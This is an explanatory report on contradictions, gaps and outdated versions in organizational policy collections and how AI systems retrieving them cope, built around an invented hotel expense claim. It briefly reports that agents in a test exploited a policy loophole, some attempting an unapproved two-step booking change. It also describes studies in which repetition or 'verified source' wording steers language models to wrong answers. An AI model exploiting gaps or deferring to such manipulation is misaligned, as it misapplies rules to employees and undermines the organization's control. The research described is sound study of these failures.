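# Resolving contradictions, gaps and outdated versions in an organization's policy documents

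## The documents, the ways they fail to agree, and one worked case

Organizations run much of their work by written rules, such as how many days of leave employees have, who must sign a purchase order, or how much a hotel room may cost on a business trip. A policy document is any text an organization uses to lay down what people must, may or must not do, whatever its title. Organizations usually have many of them. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictions in policy collections, used 100 personnel documents from a single local government body, containing about 1,700 clauses. Different people write such documents in different years and revise each one separately, so the collection has no single author who could keep it consistent.

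AI systems now answer questions from these collections, and some act on them by approving a payment or changing a booking. Ramp's *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI* reports that one software vendor's AI agents review more than a million expenses a month and approve three out of four in-policy expenses without human review. A system with that much discretion has to find the rule that governs each case and notice when the documents contain no such rule or more than one.

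### Policies, standards, procedures and guidelines

Most organizations arrange their rules in layers. The policy itself is broad, and other documents supply the detail. NIST's *An Introduction to Information Security*, a 2017 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes three kinds. Standards specify particular technologies, parameters or methods for use across the organization, such as a single design of identification badge, and are normally compulsory. Guidelines help staff where circumstances vary too much for a single standard, and people can follow them correctly in more than one way. Procedures give the steps of a task, such as setting up a new user account and assigning its privileges.

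The layers differ in force and audience as well as in detail. In Canada's federal government, the Treasury Board of Canada's *Foundation Framework for Treasury Board Policies* classes policies, directives and standards as mandatory, and guidelines and tools such as handbooks as voluntary. Policies set out what ministers and the senior officials who run departments must achieve, and directives set out how managers and specialists must do it.

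These labels mean different things in different organizations. In the University of Waterloo's *Guidance Document* (2025), a procedure sets out the steps required to put a policy into effect, and a guideline is only a suggestion or an aid to interpretation. Sonoma State University defines a procedure as "a type of guideline", and a guideline as a recommended practice. It also says that standards "are not policies", although its standards set minimum requirements that staff must meet. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "procedure" on a title page whether the text is binding. Manuals are even harder to classify because, as NIST notes, they may mix policy, standards, guidelines and procedures.

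Waterloo's guidance also explains how policies, procedures and guidelines become inconsistent. A university-wide policy there goes through a prescribed process with a template and consultation. Procedures and guidelines have no such process and change more often, and a guideline may follow its policy by months or years. Waterloo staff warn drafters that content can "bleed" from one kind of text into another, so that a rule which belongs in a policy appears in a guideline without the approval a policy needs. Even when every text is properly approved, an office may update one but not a related one, leaving employees with inconsistent instructions.

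### How an AI system meets the rules

The simplest way to give an AI system a policy is to write it into the standing instructions, the text that a language model receives before every conversation. The model then has the whole policy in view. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the company's own published rules for its models and the applicable instructions of developers and users. This helps settle whose instructions count, but it doesn't help when a developer has pasted two versions of the same expense policy into one set of instructions, because both come from the same source.

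Larger collections usually reach the model through retrieval, in which software searches the documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. The software first cuts the documents into passages and indexes them, often by converting each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and gives the model the question and the closest passages.

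Searching by closeness in meaning is a good way to find text on the right subject, but a poor guide to whether that text is still valid. Once the line "hotels: at most €150 a night" is separated from its document, it has no date or title, and it matches a question about hotel limits just as closely after it has been replaced as before. Developers often add retrieval to fix outdated answers, because a model's training stops at some date and the documents can be newer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) point out in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that this fails when the retrieved document is itself out of date.

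The tools an AI uses can also enforce a rule, as when payment or booking software refuses an action that breaks it. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, compared two simulated customer-service settings, an online shop and an airline, in which AI agents work under a written policy. The shop's tools contained 32 checks. For example, once an agent had modified an order, the order's status changed and the software rejected further changes. The airline's tools contained 18 checks, but according to its policy, the booking software does not verify whether a customer is entitled to a cancellation or to compensation, so the only safeguard on those questions was the model's reading of the policy. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that compiles written policies into checks on an AI agent's tool calls.

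All of these arrangements can leave the organization with a second copy of its rules, and the copies can diverge. Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* describes one example, a product that compares card transactions and reimbursement claims with a customer's written policy, cites the text it relies on, and recommends approval, rejection or review by a person. Customers may let it approve clear cases automatically. To prepare it, Ramp converts the customer's policy into a structured version for the AI, removes anything irrelevant to enforcement, and may add rules from the customer's travel settings. Neither this conversion nor later changes to the AI's version alter the PDF that employees read and sign, and employees are not notified of the later changes.

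Employees who text a question to the service get an answer from the PDF, but the reviewing agent checks their claims against the structured version. If the finance team lowers a limit only in the structured version, an employee can follow the service's advice and still have her claim rejected. The agent also cannot read hyperlinks, so if a policy only links to a separate sales procedure, the agent doesn't have that procedure's rules. The product records which policy version it used for each expense, so a reviewer can at least reconstruct what happened.

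### Conflict, gap and superseded version

Two provisions are in *conflict* when they cover the same situation and no course of action satisfies both. For example, a staff handbook gives the department head the final decision on unpaid leave, but a later memo gives it to the personnel director.

Both halves of the definition matter. In an example from As Sami and colleagues, a university grants its faculty one amount of leave and its temporary staff a smaller one. The rules differ but don't conflict, because they never apply to the same employee. A program that compares sentences without checking whom they cover will report this difference in scope as a contradiction. But if the university hires a professor on a temporary contract, she belongs to both groups, and someone has to decide which rule covers her. Real conflicts often contain no opposing words. They may concern who approves a request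 or which of two forms to use. As Sami and colleagues found real conflicts in a university's regulations and a federal agency's personnel policies.

Under this definition, whether a limit and a permission conflict can depend on whose decision is considered. Suppose one text allows €220 a night for a hotel and another caps the rate at €180. A traveller can satisfy both by finding a room for €170. But the finance office cannot satisfy both if it receives a receipt for €210, since it must either pay the full rate or cut it. The finance office's decision is the relevant one for an AI that reviews claims, so the AI should treat the two texts as conflicting.

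A *gap* is a situation that needs a decision but that no authoritative text settles. A text is authoritative if someone with the power to bind the organization on that matter issued it through the required approval. For example, an expense policy sets limits for hotels and meals, but an employee on a two-week project rents a furnished flat, which no text mentions.

Ramp read 10,000 expense policies and found that 66% set a daily meal cap, 65% specify when an employee needs a receipt, 48% include a submission deadline, and only 7% set an allowable amount for flights, the most expensive category. Companies with vague policies had roughly twice the rate of expenses sent back to a person. These figures come from a vendor that sells a tool for rewriting policies. Some of the missing limits may also exist in another document or in the booking software, and those omissions would not strictly be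 gaps. Still, the percentages show that an AI reviewer will regularly meet questions its main document does not answer.

Policies often cover a topic only in part. Cao separates policies that leave out a whole scenario from those that cover the topic but omit a boundary, depend on an undefined term, or give clear rules without specifying whether people may combine them. The airline policy is an example of the last kind. Passengers with basic economy, the cheapest fare, cannot modify their flights, but they can change cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether they may upgrade first and then modify the flight as holders of a better ticket, so an agent could defend either answer. A human clerk in doubt would ask a supervisor, but the AI agents in the test each improvised, some attempting the two-step change and others refusing it.

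A *superseded version* is a text that was once in force but the organization has since replaced, in whole or in part. For example, the 2023 expense policy capped hotels at €150 a night, and the 2026 policy raised the cap to €180.

A superseded document can mislead because it is genuine, was once correct, and may look exactly like its successor apart from one number. But it is sometimes still the right one to use. Ahmed and colleagues stress that the same unchanged document can be right for a question at one date and wrong at another. A claim for a trip in 2024, for example, may well fall under the 2024 rules, so deleting every old version would remove some correct answers along with the outdated ones.

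### One expense claim

The following invented expense claim combines these problems. On 20 February 2026, a salesperson booked a hotel for a client visit. She stayed three nights from 10 March at €210 a night and now claims €630. The company's AI system has to work out how much to pay her, and five texts are relevant.

| Text | Date and status | Limit per night | Payout on this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
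| Global Expense Policy, version 3 | 2023; still in the search index | €150 | €450 |
| Global Expense Policy, version 4 | Effective 1 March 2026; silent on precedence | €180 | €540 |
| Sales Travel Procedure | 2024; covers client visits | €220 | €630 |
| Global Expense Policy, version 5 | Draft | €200 | €600 |
| Finance manager's chat message | Informal statement that €250 is fine | €250 | €630 |

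Each payout is the number of nights times the lower of the room rate and the limit, or 3 × min(€210, limit). Under version 4, the company pays 3 × €180 = €540, and the salesperson pays the remaining €90. The last two rows show what the payout would be if the draft or the chat message counted.

Version 4 takes effect between the booking and the stay, so the choice between €450 and €540 may depend on which of those dates counts. The Sales Travel Procedure dates from 2024, when version 3 was the company's general policy, and it already departed from that version's €150 cap. Version 4 contains nothing on whether that departure is still allowed. The procedure and version 4 both cover a hotel on a client visit in March but lead to different payments, and the general policy has no rule for choosing between them.

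The sales procedure and the chat message both lead to €630, so a reviewer who sees only that figure cannot tell which one the AI relied on. For the reviewer to check the answer, it has to name the text it used and the version of that text.

Work on a claim like this proceeds in the following order:

1. Decide which of the texts count as policy.
2. Mark which version of each is in force, and from when.
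3. Keep superseded versions from passing as current ones in the AI's answers.
4. Search the remaining documents for contradictions.
5. Choose the version for a matter already under way by fixing its reference date, the date of the event that decides which rules apply.
6. Check the internal rules against the law.
7. Apply any order-of-precedence clause, a provision that settles which document prevails.
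8. Failing that, try the traditional maxims that prefer the higher, the later or the more specific rule.
9. Encode the rules, exceptions and priorities in formal logic where a program is to apply them.
10. Deal with whatever no document answers.
11. Decide whether the AI should settle the matter or pass it to a person with the authority to do so.
12. Test how the system behaves when its documents disagree.

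## Decide which texts count as policy

Two of the five texts in the expense case, the draft and the finance manager's chat message, may not be binding. An AI system should check whether they are before it looks for contradictions, because version 4's €180 limit conflicts with the chat message only if the message can bind the company.

### Five tests of authority

To find out whether a text is authoritative, and whether it commands anything, a reviewer asks five questions about it.

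| Question | Where to look | A text that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | Title page or document record | An unsigned page on a team wiki |
| Did the issuer have power over this matter? | Delegation schedule, a list of who may decide what | A hotel limit from the head of personnel, who may make rules only on leave |
| Did it get the required approval? | Signature or minutes | A draft awaiting the finance director |
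| Is it in the official register? | The organization's list of approved policies | A PDF on a shared drive |
| Do its words command or advise? | The text itself: "must" and "may not", or "should" and "we recommend" | A tip to book early |

Whether a text is authoritative depends on who issued it, whether they had the power to do so, and whether it was approved. The policy register is evidence of these facts, but it can be wrong. If a policy with the right signature is missing from the register, the AI should report the omission to the policy office instead of ignoring the policy.

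Whether a text is authoritative is separate from whether its wording makes something mandatory. A properly approved guideline that recommends hotels under €160 is authoritative, but a traveller who pays €170 has not broken a rule. If a help-desk clerk writes "employees must book under €160" on an FAQ page on her own initiative, the word "must" does not give her the authority to set that limit.

The idea behind such tests comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He distinguished primary rules, which govern what people do, from secondary rules, which are about other rules. One secondary rule, the rule of recognition, sets the criteria for whether any other rule in a legal system is valid. If the criterion is enactment by Parliament, a ban on killing is valid because Parliament enacted it, not because it is wise or often repeated. Similarly, a company might treat an expense rule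 as valid once the finance director has signed it and the policy office has registered it.

Someone can always ask what makes that criterion valid. The answer may be a board resolution, and the board's authority comes from the company's articles and company law, but the chain has to stop somewhere. In Hart's account, it stops at officials' practice of using these criteria and treating them as binding. So if an organization has never written its criteria down, whoever sets up the AI has to find out which documents managers, auditors and finance staff treat as binding, and get someone senior to confirm the answer in writing.

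### Rules and guidance in US administrative law

US federal agencies produce regulations, manuals, opinion letters, staff memos and speeches, and courts have spent decades working out which of them are binding. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the basic division between *legislative rules* and *interpretive rules*. To make a legislative rule, an agency publishes a notice of the proposal, takes written comments and responds to the significant ones, and issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. A rule made this way has the force of law. An interpretive rule tells the public how the agency reads the statutes and regulations it administers. The agency can issue one without notice and comment, but it doesn't have the force of law.

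The dispute in *Perez* shows how quickly guidance can change. In letters in 1999 and 2001, the Department of Labor advised that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. After issuing new regulations in 2004, it took the opposite view in a 2006 letter, then withdrew that letter in 2010 and returned to its original position. It never asked for public comment on any of these interpretations. A trade association argued that so large a change amounted to amending the regulation. The Court disagreed, holding that an agency must amend a regulation through the same procedure it used to issue it, but needs no more procedure to change an interpretation than it needed to adopt the first one.

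Both points apply to a company. If the finance director has to sign the expense policy, she also has to sign any change to its €180 limit, so a manager can't change the limit by sending a message. The help desk can reverse an answer as easily as it wrote it, so an AI that quotes one should give the answer's date.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) limits when a court must accept an agency's reading of its own regulation. The regulation must still be genuinely ambiguous after the court has studied its text, structure, history and purpose. The agency's reading must be reasonable, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment, not an argument invented for a lawsuit. The reading must also be the agency's "authoritative" or "official position", not an ad hoc statement.

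The Court illustrated the official-position test with earlier cases. Staff memoranda qualified because the agency had published them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, even though the agency's head had never approved them. A mid-level official's speech did not qualify, nor did an informal memo recounting a phone call between employees. A reading that fails the test has only the "power to persuade", so a judge may still adopt it if its reasoning is good.

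Companies aren't subject to these procedures and can make their own as light as they like, but they can borrow the order of the questions. *Kisor* starts with whether the rule is unclear, because if a rule has only one reasonable meaning, a different "interpretation" is really a new rule. A limit of €180 a night has only one reasonable meaning, so the message that €250 is fine is at best an exception to version 4, not an interpretation of it.

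### What informal guidance is good for

Guidance is most useful where the approved text is vague. Suppose a policy allows "reasonable" laundry costs on long trips, and an FAQ from the office responsible for the policy gives €30 a week as the usual amount. The FAQ doesn't set a limit, but it is good evidence of how that office interprets "reasonable". An AI may use the figure if it tells the employee its source.

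US law is unsettled on how much weight such explanations deserve. Reason's *A new Supreme Court case tests the limits of judicial deference* (2026) describes *Beaird v. United States*, a case about a convicted felon who had a gun. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, he faced a longer sentence if the gun could take a "large capacity magazine". The guidelines give no number, but the US Sentencing Commission's commentary sets the line at more than 15 rounds, and Beaird's magazine held 17. Under *Stinson v. United States* (1993), this commentary is authoritative unless it breaks a higher law, is inconsistent with the guideline or plainly misreads it.

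Beaird argues that a 17-round magazine is an ordinary size and that the court was wrong to defer to the commentary. When the Supreme Court heard the case in October 2026, Justice Samuel Alito pressed Beaird's lawyer on how a judge could define "large" without the commentary, according to Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026). A company can avoid most of this argument by adding one sentence to the policy stating whether its FAQs are binding.

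### When a handbook or a message binds the employer

A company can't always rely on its internal tests in court, because judges also look at what the employer told the employee. Solicitors Journal's *Chandrashekarappa v Wipro* describes a British appeal from 2026. In March 2020 the IT company Wipro told sales staff in a presentation that they could earn up to 1% of a new client's first-year invoices if a manager called the Sector Lead approved. An employee helped win a large client, and the Sector Lead approved the full 1% with the words "I am ok. Go ahead." Weeks later Wipro added a requirement for more senior approval and capped the bonus at $150,000. Without the cap, the bonus would have been £516,082.

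The appeal tribunal held Wipro to the original terms in its presentation, even though the slides opened with a disclaimer that the final policy document would overrule them, as Freeths' *Bonus schemes* notes. The Sector Lead later indicated that he needed sign-off from his superiors, but the tribunal gave this no weight because the presentation had made his approval the only condition.

A disclaimer also failed to protect the employer in *Hall v. City of Plainview*, a Minnesota case. The city refused to pay a dismissed manager for 1,778.73 hours of unused leave, saying the manager had not given enough notice, and the manager sued. The city's handbook stated generally that its policies were not a contract. According to Faegre Drinker's *Minnesota Supreme Court Rules That Handbook Policies Can Be Contractual Notwithstanding Disclaimer* (2021), the court held 5–2 that this statement did not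 by itself defeat the claim.

A manager's agreement can bind the organization even if the manager had no authority to make it. In *Court of Appeal ruling regarding bonus agreements*, Bains (2024) reports that a court held an employer to a bonus agreement between an employee and a head of department because the employee could reasonably believe that the head had the power to make it. The employer had issued no guidance on what heads of department could approve. Publishing the delegation schedule to all staff would make such a belief harder to defend.

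Unwritten rules, which a document search won't find, sometimes count as well. Verlint and Barbalat's *Ontario, Canada Court Upholds Verbal Bonus Policy* describes a 2026 judgment that upheld a longstanding verbal policy of paying bonuses only to people still employed on the payment date, and calls it a rare win for an employer relying on a verbal policy.

If an AI decides that a message isn't policy, an employee who spent money because of it may still have a claim. The AI should pay what the policies support and pass the rest to a person, without telling her that she has no claim.

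### Giving a retrieved passage its rank

Retrieval separates a passage from its document, so the evidence for the five tests doesn't reach the model unless someone attaches it to the passage. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) argues that similarity search is fundamentally unsuited to legal texts because a norm's validity depends on formal acts such as enactment and repeal. Drawing on Hart, de Martim adds that a system without a record of those acts can't distinguish a valid norm from one that is merely common in the collection. The paper is about legislation and contains no experiment.

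*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), an experiment on the effect of repetition, gives the argument some support. The researchers tested 13 language models on 7,440 pairs of tables about invented entities such as people, companies and places. The tables in each pair disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much each model's choice changed. All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. When both tables had sources, the models as a group favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

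The models preferred sources with higher standing, but repetition easily overturned this preference. When the researchers showed one social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all the models switched to the repeated version, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. The shift was about 34 points when the two copies came from different users, but only about 6 when a single copy carried both users' names, and in that case the models still preferred the government's table. Repeating the text mattered much more than the number of users named as its source. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Extra training of one small model cut the effect by up to 79%.

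These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so today's leading systems may do better. The contrast between a government agency and a social media user is also sharper than the one between a policy and a team FAQ. Still, many companies create the same risk when an FAQ, a wiki page and a set of training slides all repeat the same unofficial limit. Software can reduce this risk by merging identical passages before passing them to the model, while keeping the name of every source.

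A passage that calls itself official still needs a record of approval. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines cases where a claim in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, and finds that the response varies with how authoritative the claim's wording is. Anyone can write such wording. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), the strongest of four test phrasings is "According to the verified source, it is X", and X is always a wrong answer. A model might likewise give more weight to an unapproved document because it is headed "official policy".

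Ordinary software should therefore take the label from the register and attach it to each passage, along with the issuer, the approval and whether the text is mandatory or advisory. A stricter design keeps informal texts in a separate index and gives their passages to the model under a separate heading, so that a chat message never appears among the rules.

### The draft and the chat message

Suppose the company's delegation schedule authorizes the finance director to set travel limits, and she signed versions 3 and 4 of the expense policy and approved the Sales Travel Procedure. All three texts are then authoritative, although version 3 may no longer be in force.

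Draft version 5 does not count as policy because nobody has signed off on it, so it cannot support the €600 payout. Its wording is as firm as version 4's, and a search for "hotel limit" will find it just as easily, but it shows only that someone in finance has proposed a higher limit.

The chat message does not count as policy because the finance manager has no power to set or waive limits. Only the Sales Travel Procedure could still justify the €630. If the salesperson had the message before she booked on 20 February, and the AI applies version 4, a person in finance should decide who pays the remaining €90.

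The result changes if the delegation schedule lets the finance manager approve in writing rates of up to €250 a night. The message can then count as a valid decision about one trip, much like the Sector Lead's reply at Wipro. The company pays 3 × min(€210, €250) = €630, and the general limit still applies to everyone else.

Before paying, the AI has to check that the message meets the terms of the manager's power. The message must concern this traveller and this trip, take the form the schedule requires and, if the schedule calls for prior approval, predate the booking. If the manager can approve only up to €200 a night, the message exceeds that power, and someone in finance has to decide whether to honour it up to the limit, for a payout of €600, or not at all. If the exception is valid in full, the claim comes to €630 whether the general policy or the Sales Travel Procedure prevails, so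 the AI can pay it without settling that conflict.

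## Mark which version is in force

Versions 3 and 4 of the expense policy are both authoritative, but they apply at different times. Version 3 was written three years before version 4, so its text can't show that version 4 has replaced it. An AI system that finds version 3 therefore needs a separate record of when each version took effect, when it stopped applying and what replaced it. Keeping that record is part of *document control*, an organization's routine for issuing, changing and withdrawing documents.

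### From draft to archive

Most of the steps below appear in a procedure from MDSAP (2021), the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which several countries' regulators run together:

1. **Draft.** The author obtains a document number and writes the text with the word "DRAFT" across every page.
2. **Review.** Experts and future users comment, and a council of the participating regulators recommends approval, changes or rejection.
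3. **Approve.** The council's chair signs and dates the document. A manager may sign changes that have little impact.
4. **Publish.** Staff give the document a version number, enter its dates in a master list and post it on the program's website.
5. **Withdraw.** Staff take the old text out of use. IAEA's *Control of documents*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the aim as preventing "the unintended use of obsolete documents".
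6. **Keep.** The old text goes into an archive, where nobody can mistake it for the current one.

MDSAP keeps separate dates for signing, publication and minor revisions. The revision date matters because staff can correct a published document without changing its version number, so "version 4" may refer to two slightly different texts. But MDSAP defines the effective date as the day the chair signs, so its system can't record a policy signed in February that takes effect in March. A company register should record the signing date and the effective date separately.

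### What the standards require

ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, covers document control in clause 7.5. In guidance on the 2015 edition, ISO (2019) explains that the clause applies to every document in the quality management system, including work instructions and forms that the standard doesn't specifically require. A new edition came out on 16 September 2026, according to Behaviour's *Training in 2027*. Its final draft, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), keeps document control in clause 7.5.3.

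ISO's management standards share clause numbers and core wording under the *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 7.5.3 Control of Documented Information* quotes the information-security standard's version of the clause. It requires organizations to make documents available and suitable for use where and when people need them, control changes (for example, through version control), and address how long to keep documents and how to dispose of them. The clause doesn't mention obsolete documents, so each company has to work out how to deal with them.

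ISO 13485, the corresponding standard for makers of medical devices, is more explicit. According to ISO 13485 Expert, clause 4.2.4 requires manufacturers to prevent unintended use of obsolete documents and to mark any they keep. I3CGlobal's *ISO 13485 Document Control* adds that manufacturers should keep at least one copy of each obsolete document for a period that depends on the device's lifespan and on regulation. A pacemaker may stay in a patient for years after the factory has changed its procedures, and an investigator may then need the instructions the factory followed when it built the device.

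These requirements are now part of US regulation, because FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) based the rules for device makers on ISO 13485. The FDA published the change on 2 February 2024, and it took effect on 2 February 2026, as NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* confirms. The FDA also explained that an "approved" document under ISO 13485 has a signature and a date, both of which can be electronic.

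eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) adopts a specific edition of ISO 13485, the third, dated 1 March 2016. If ISO publishes a fourth edition, US manufacturers will still have to follow the third until the FDA amends its regulation. A document can therefore remain binding on others after its publisher has replaced it.

Documents can also keep citing clause numbers from an old edition after a new one replaces it. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, places document control in clause 4.2.3 of the 2016 edition and control of records in 4.2.4, but those numbers match the 2003 edition. The FDA regulation cites clause 4.2.5 for records.

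ISO 15489, the records management standard, applies to archived texts. It treats records as evidence of what an organization did, and its 2016 edition lists authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability as the qualities they need. If someone updates an old policy by typing over it, the file loses its integrity as a record of the earlier rule.

### The fields each document needs

A register needs at least nine fields for each version. The table shows them for the three issued texts in the expense case, as they stand when the salesperson files her claim. The codes and owners are invented.

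| Field | What it records | Expense Policy, version 3 | Expense Policy, version 4 | Sales Travel Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code that all versions share | FIN-07 | FIN-07 | SAL-12 |
| Version | Place in the sequence | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Status | Draft, approved, in force, superseded or withdrawn | Superseded | In force | In force |
| Effective from | First day in force | 2023 | 1 March 2026 | 2024 |
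| Effective to | Last day in force | 28 February 2026 | Open | Open |
| Supersedes | The text it replaces, and how much of it | Version 2, in full | Version 3, in full | Nothing |
| Owner | Who answers for its content | Finance director | Finance director | Head of sales |
| Scope | Which people and activities it covers | All business expenses | All business expenses | Client visits |
| Jurisdiction | Where it applies | All countries | All countries | Not stated |

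"Open" means that version 4 has no planned end date. "Not stated" means that nobody has recorded where the Sales Travel Procedure applies, so the policy office has to ask the head of sales. The office should also replace the bare years with full dates, although the missing detail doesn't affect a trip in March 2026.

Software should work out each version's status from its approval and dates. If the finance director signed version 4 in early February, it was approved but not yet in force when the salesperson booked on 20 February. A status that someone typed in that day would have been wrong by 1 March. The "supersedes" field lets the software close version 3 on the day before version 4 starts. Two texts in force can still conflict, as version 4 and the Sales Travel Procedure do.

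An organization with thousands of old files doesn't have to fill in every field by hand. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system for documents that exist in many versions. The system takes version numbers from filenames and headers where possible and otherwise uses a language model to extract them. On the software documents tested, the two methods gave accuracy within three percentage points of each other. Simply filtering on the document and version fields gave correct answers to 85.5% of questions, against 86.1% with a more elaborate graph of the same versions. An extra index of the differences between versions added 12 to 36 points on questions about what had changed and when.

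### When a rule applied and when the system learned of it

Effective dates show when a rule applied, but not when the organization's software recorded it. The two differ whenever someone makes a retroactive correction. De Martim uses the database terms *valid time* for the period in which a rule has effect and *transaction time* for when the official system recorded it.

Suppose version 4 also caps meals. The finance director signed a cap of €60 a day, but the policy office typed €50 into the published text. On 5 April the AI reviewed an employee's meals for 12 March, which had cost €58, and paid €50. The office noticed the error on 20 April and corrected it with effect from 1 March. The register should now hold two rows:

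| Meal cap | Applies from | In the system from | In the system until |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 1 March | 1 March | 19 April |
| €60 | 1 March | 20 April | Open |

To look up a rule, the software needs the date of the event and the date whose records it should use. It picks the row that applied on the first date and was in the system on the second. For meals on 12 March, today's records give a cap of €60, so the company owes the employee another €8. The records as they stood on 5 April give a cap of €50, so the AI correctly applied the rule it had. If the office had overwritten €50 with €60, it could still have paid the €8, but an auditor would have found an underpayment with no explanation.

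Valid time sometimes needs to be divided further. De Martim notes that the European Legislation Identifier, a standard for describing laws online, has separate fields for the date a law enters into force and the date it becomes applicable. A travel policy could likewise enter into force on 1 March but apply only to trips employees book after that day.

### Amendments to single clauses

Many changes replace only one clause. An amendment typically states only the new wording, so anyone who wants the full text for a given date has to apply every amendment up to that date in order. De Martim's example is Article 6 of the Brazilian constitution, which lists social rights. An amendment added housing in 2000, and later ones added food, transport and a basic income. A system that holds only the current text will wrongly report that Brazilians had a constitutional right to housing in 1999.

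The same thing happens in a company when an approved memo raises the meal cap in version 3. If the policy office marks all of version 3 as superseded, the hotel limit looks outdated too, even though the memo didn't change it. If the office marks nothing, both the old and new meal caps look current. The register therefore needs a separate row for each clause, with its own dates and a link to the text that changed it.

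When version 4 of a policy is issued, someone has to decide whether a memo that amended version 3 still applies. ISO answered this question in the foreword to its draft of the new ISO 9001, which "cancels and replaces" the 2015 edition and incorporates a 2024 amendment to it. A new policy may also address the same subject as an old one without naming it. For laws, de Martim recommends that software either rely on an official decision that the old rule has ended or flag the question for a person, and a company can do the same.

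The UK's official legislation website, legislation.gov.uk, is an example of this approach. For many Acts, readers can choose a past date and see the text as it stood then, with notes naming the law that made each change. The site also warns readers about known amendments that its editors haven't yet applied. Stuhlmann and colleagues used 355 of these point-in-time versions from just five Acts, which suggests how quickly versions accumulate.

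The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, has a similar notice. Its copy of the FDA's rules is shown as up to date as of 16 July 2026 and last amended on 9 July. A company register could show both kinds of date, so that an AI can tell whether a policy hasn't changed or nobody has updated the register.

### Regional editions and stray copies

Some versions are meant to exist side by side. If the German and Irish offices each have their own edition of version 4, with different meal caps, both are current, and only the jurisdiction field distinguishes them. Software that picks the newest file will give Irish employees the German edition as soon as the German office corrects a typo in it.

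Dates also don't reliably show the order of versions. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that versions 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 of the programming language Python came out on the same day, and that the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than the documentation for 3.8.10. The "supersedes" field gives the order directly.

A file called "expense_policy_final_v3" on a shared drive has none of these fields. MDSAP treats any user-made copy as uncontrolled. Its pages carry the words "Uncontrolled when printed" and an address for the current text, and users have to check that they have the latest version. An AI that retrieves a stray copy may not make that check, so software can compare each file with the registered versions before indexing it. A file with identical text can take its fields from the version it matches, but one with small differences should go to the policy office, since someone may have edited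 it. The file's modification date doesn't help, because it shows when someone saved the file, not when the rule began.

### Signs that the register has failed

Software can check the register every night for two versions of one document that are both in force for the same people, place and day. It can also look for superseded versions with no end date, and for days between versions when no rule was in force.

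Another check is whether links on the intranet and in other policies lead to old copies. Some of those links may be deliberate. In ISO's standards, a reference with a date means only that edition, and a reference without one means the latest edition, including any amendments. A company can adopt the same convention, so that a procedure citing "the Global Expense Policy" always refers to the latest version, while one citing "version 3" refers to version 3 until the procedure's owner changes it. A link that doesn't specify a version should point to the document's identifier, so that it always opens the current text.

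A policy that is past its review date normally remains in force, because a review date is when the owner should look at the policy again, not when it expires. MDSAP requires a full review every sixty months, including a check for consistency with other policies, so a document dated 15 March 2021 is due for review in March 2026. If that review is missed, the AI should keep applying the policy, mention that the review is late and notify the owner, unless the policy's own terms make it lapse without a review.

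Some events should trigger a review before the scheduled date. If the head of sales had reviewed the Sales Travel Procedure when version 4 came out, the company could have decided then whether the €220 limit still applied.

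## Keep superseded versions out of an AI's answers

Once the register marks version 3 of the expense policy as superseded, anyone who checks the register will use version 4. Retrieval software won't check the register unless someone builds that step into it.

### Why a search returns both versions

Suppose version 3 contains the line "hotels: at most €150 a night", and version 4 has the same line with €180. A similarity search handles them as follows:

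1. The *embedding model*, which turns text into lists of numbers, produces almost the same list for both lines, because they differ in a single figure.
2. When an employee asks, "How much can I spend on a hotel?", the software scores each passage's list *d* against the question's list *q* by cosine similarity, *q·d* / (|*q*| |*d*|). A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common.
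3. Version 3 might score 0.82 and version 4 0.81. The software passes the highest-scoring passages to the language model, and both lines are among them.

The employee's question contains no amount and no date, so nothing in it favours one line over the other. Embedding models do badly even when the question contains a number. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 of them questions such as which stocks have a price-earnings ratio above 200. Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in the figure, such as 220 and 180. The models scored the right answer higher 54% of the time on average, and 50.6% of the time for three-digit whole numbers, compared with 50% for guessing.

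A passage can even score as more similar to a version with a changed figure than to a reworded version. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) reports a small test of 98 pairs in which average similarity was 0.81 between a statement and its contradiction, and 0.80 between a statement and its paraphrase. No similarity threshold could therefore reliably separate an updated rule from a restated one.

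Adding a version number to the question barely helps. Stuhlmann and colleagues searched the manual of PyTorch, a programming library, for the default value of a setting in version 2.0. The setting first appeared in version 2.1, so the correct answer is that 2.0 doesn't have it. The search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because the later pages discuss the setting and the 2.0 page doesn't. An employee who asks what version 3 of a policy allowed for charging an electric car could likewise get version 4's rule if only version 4 mentions charging.

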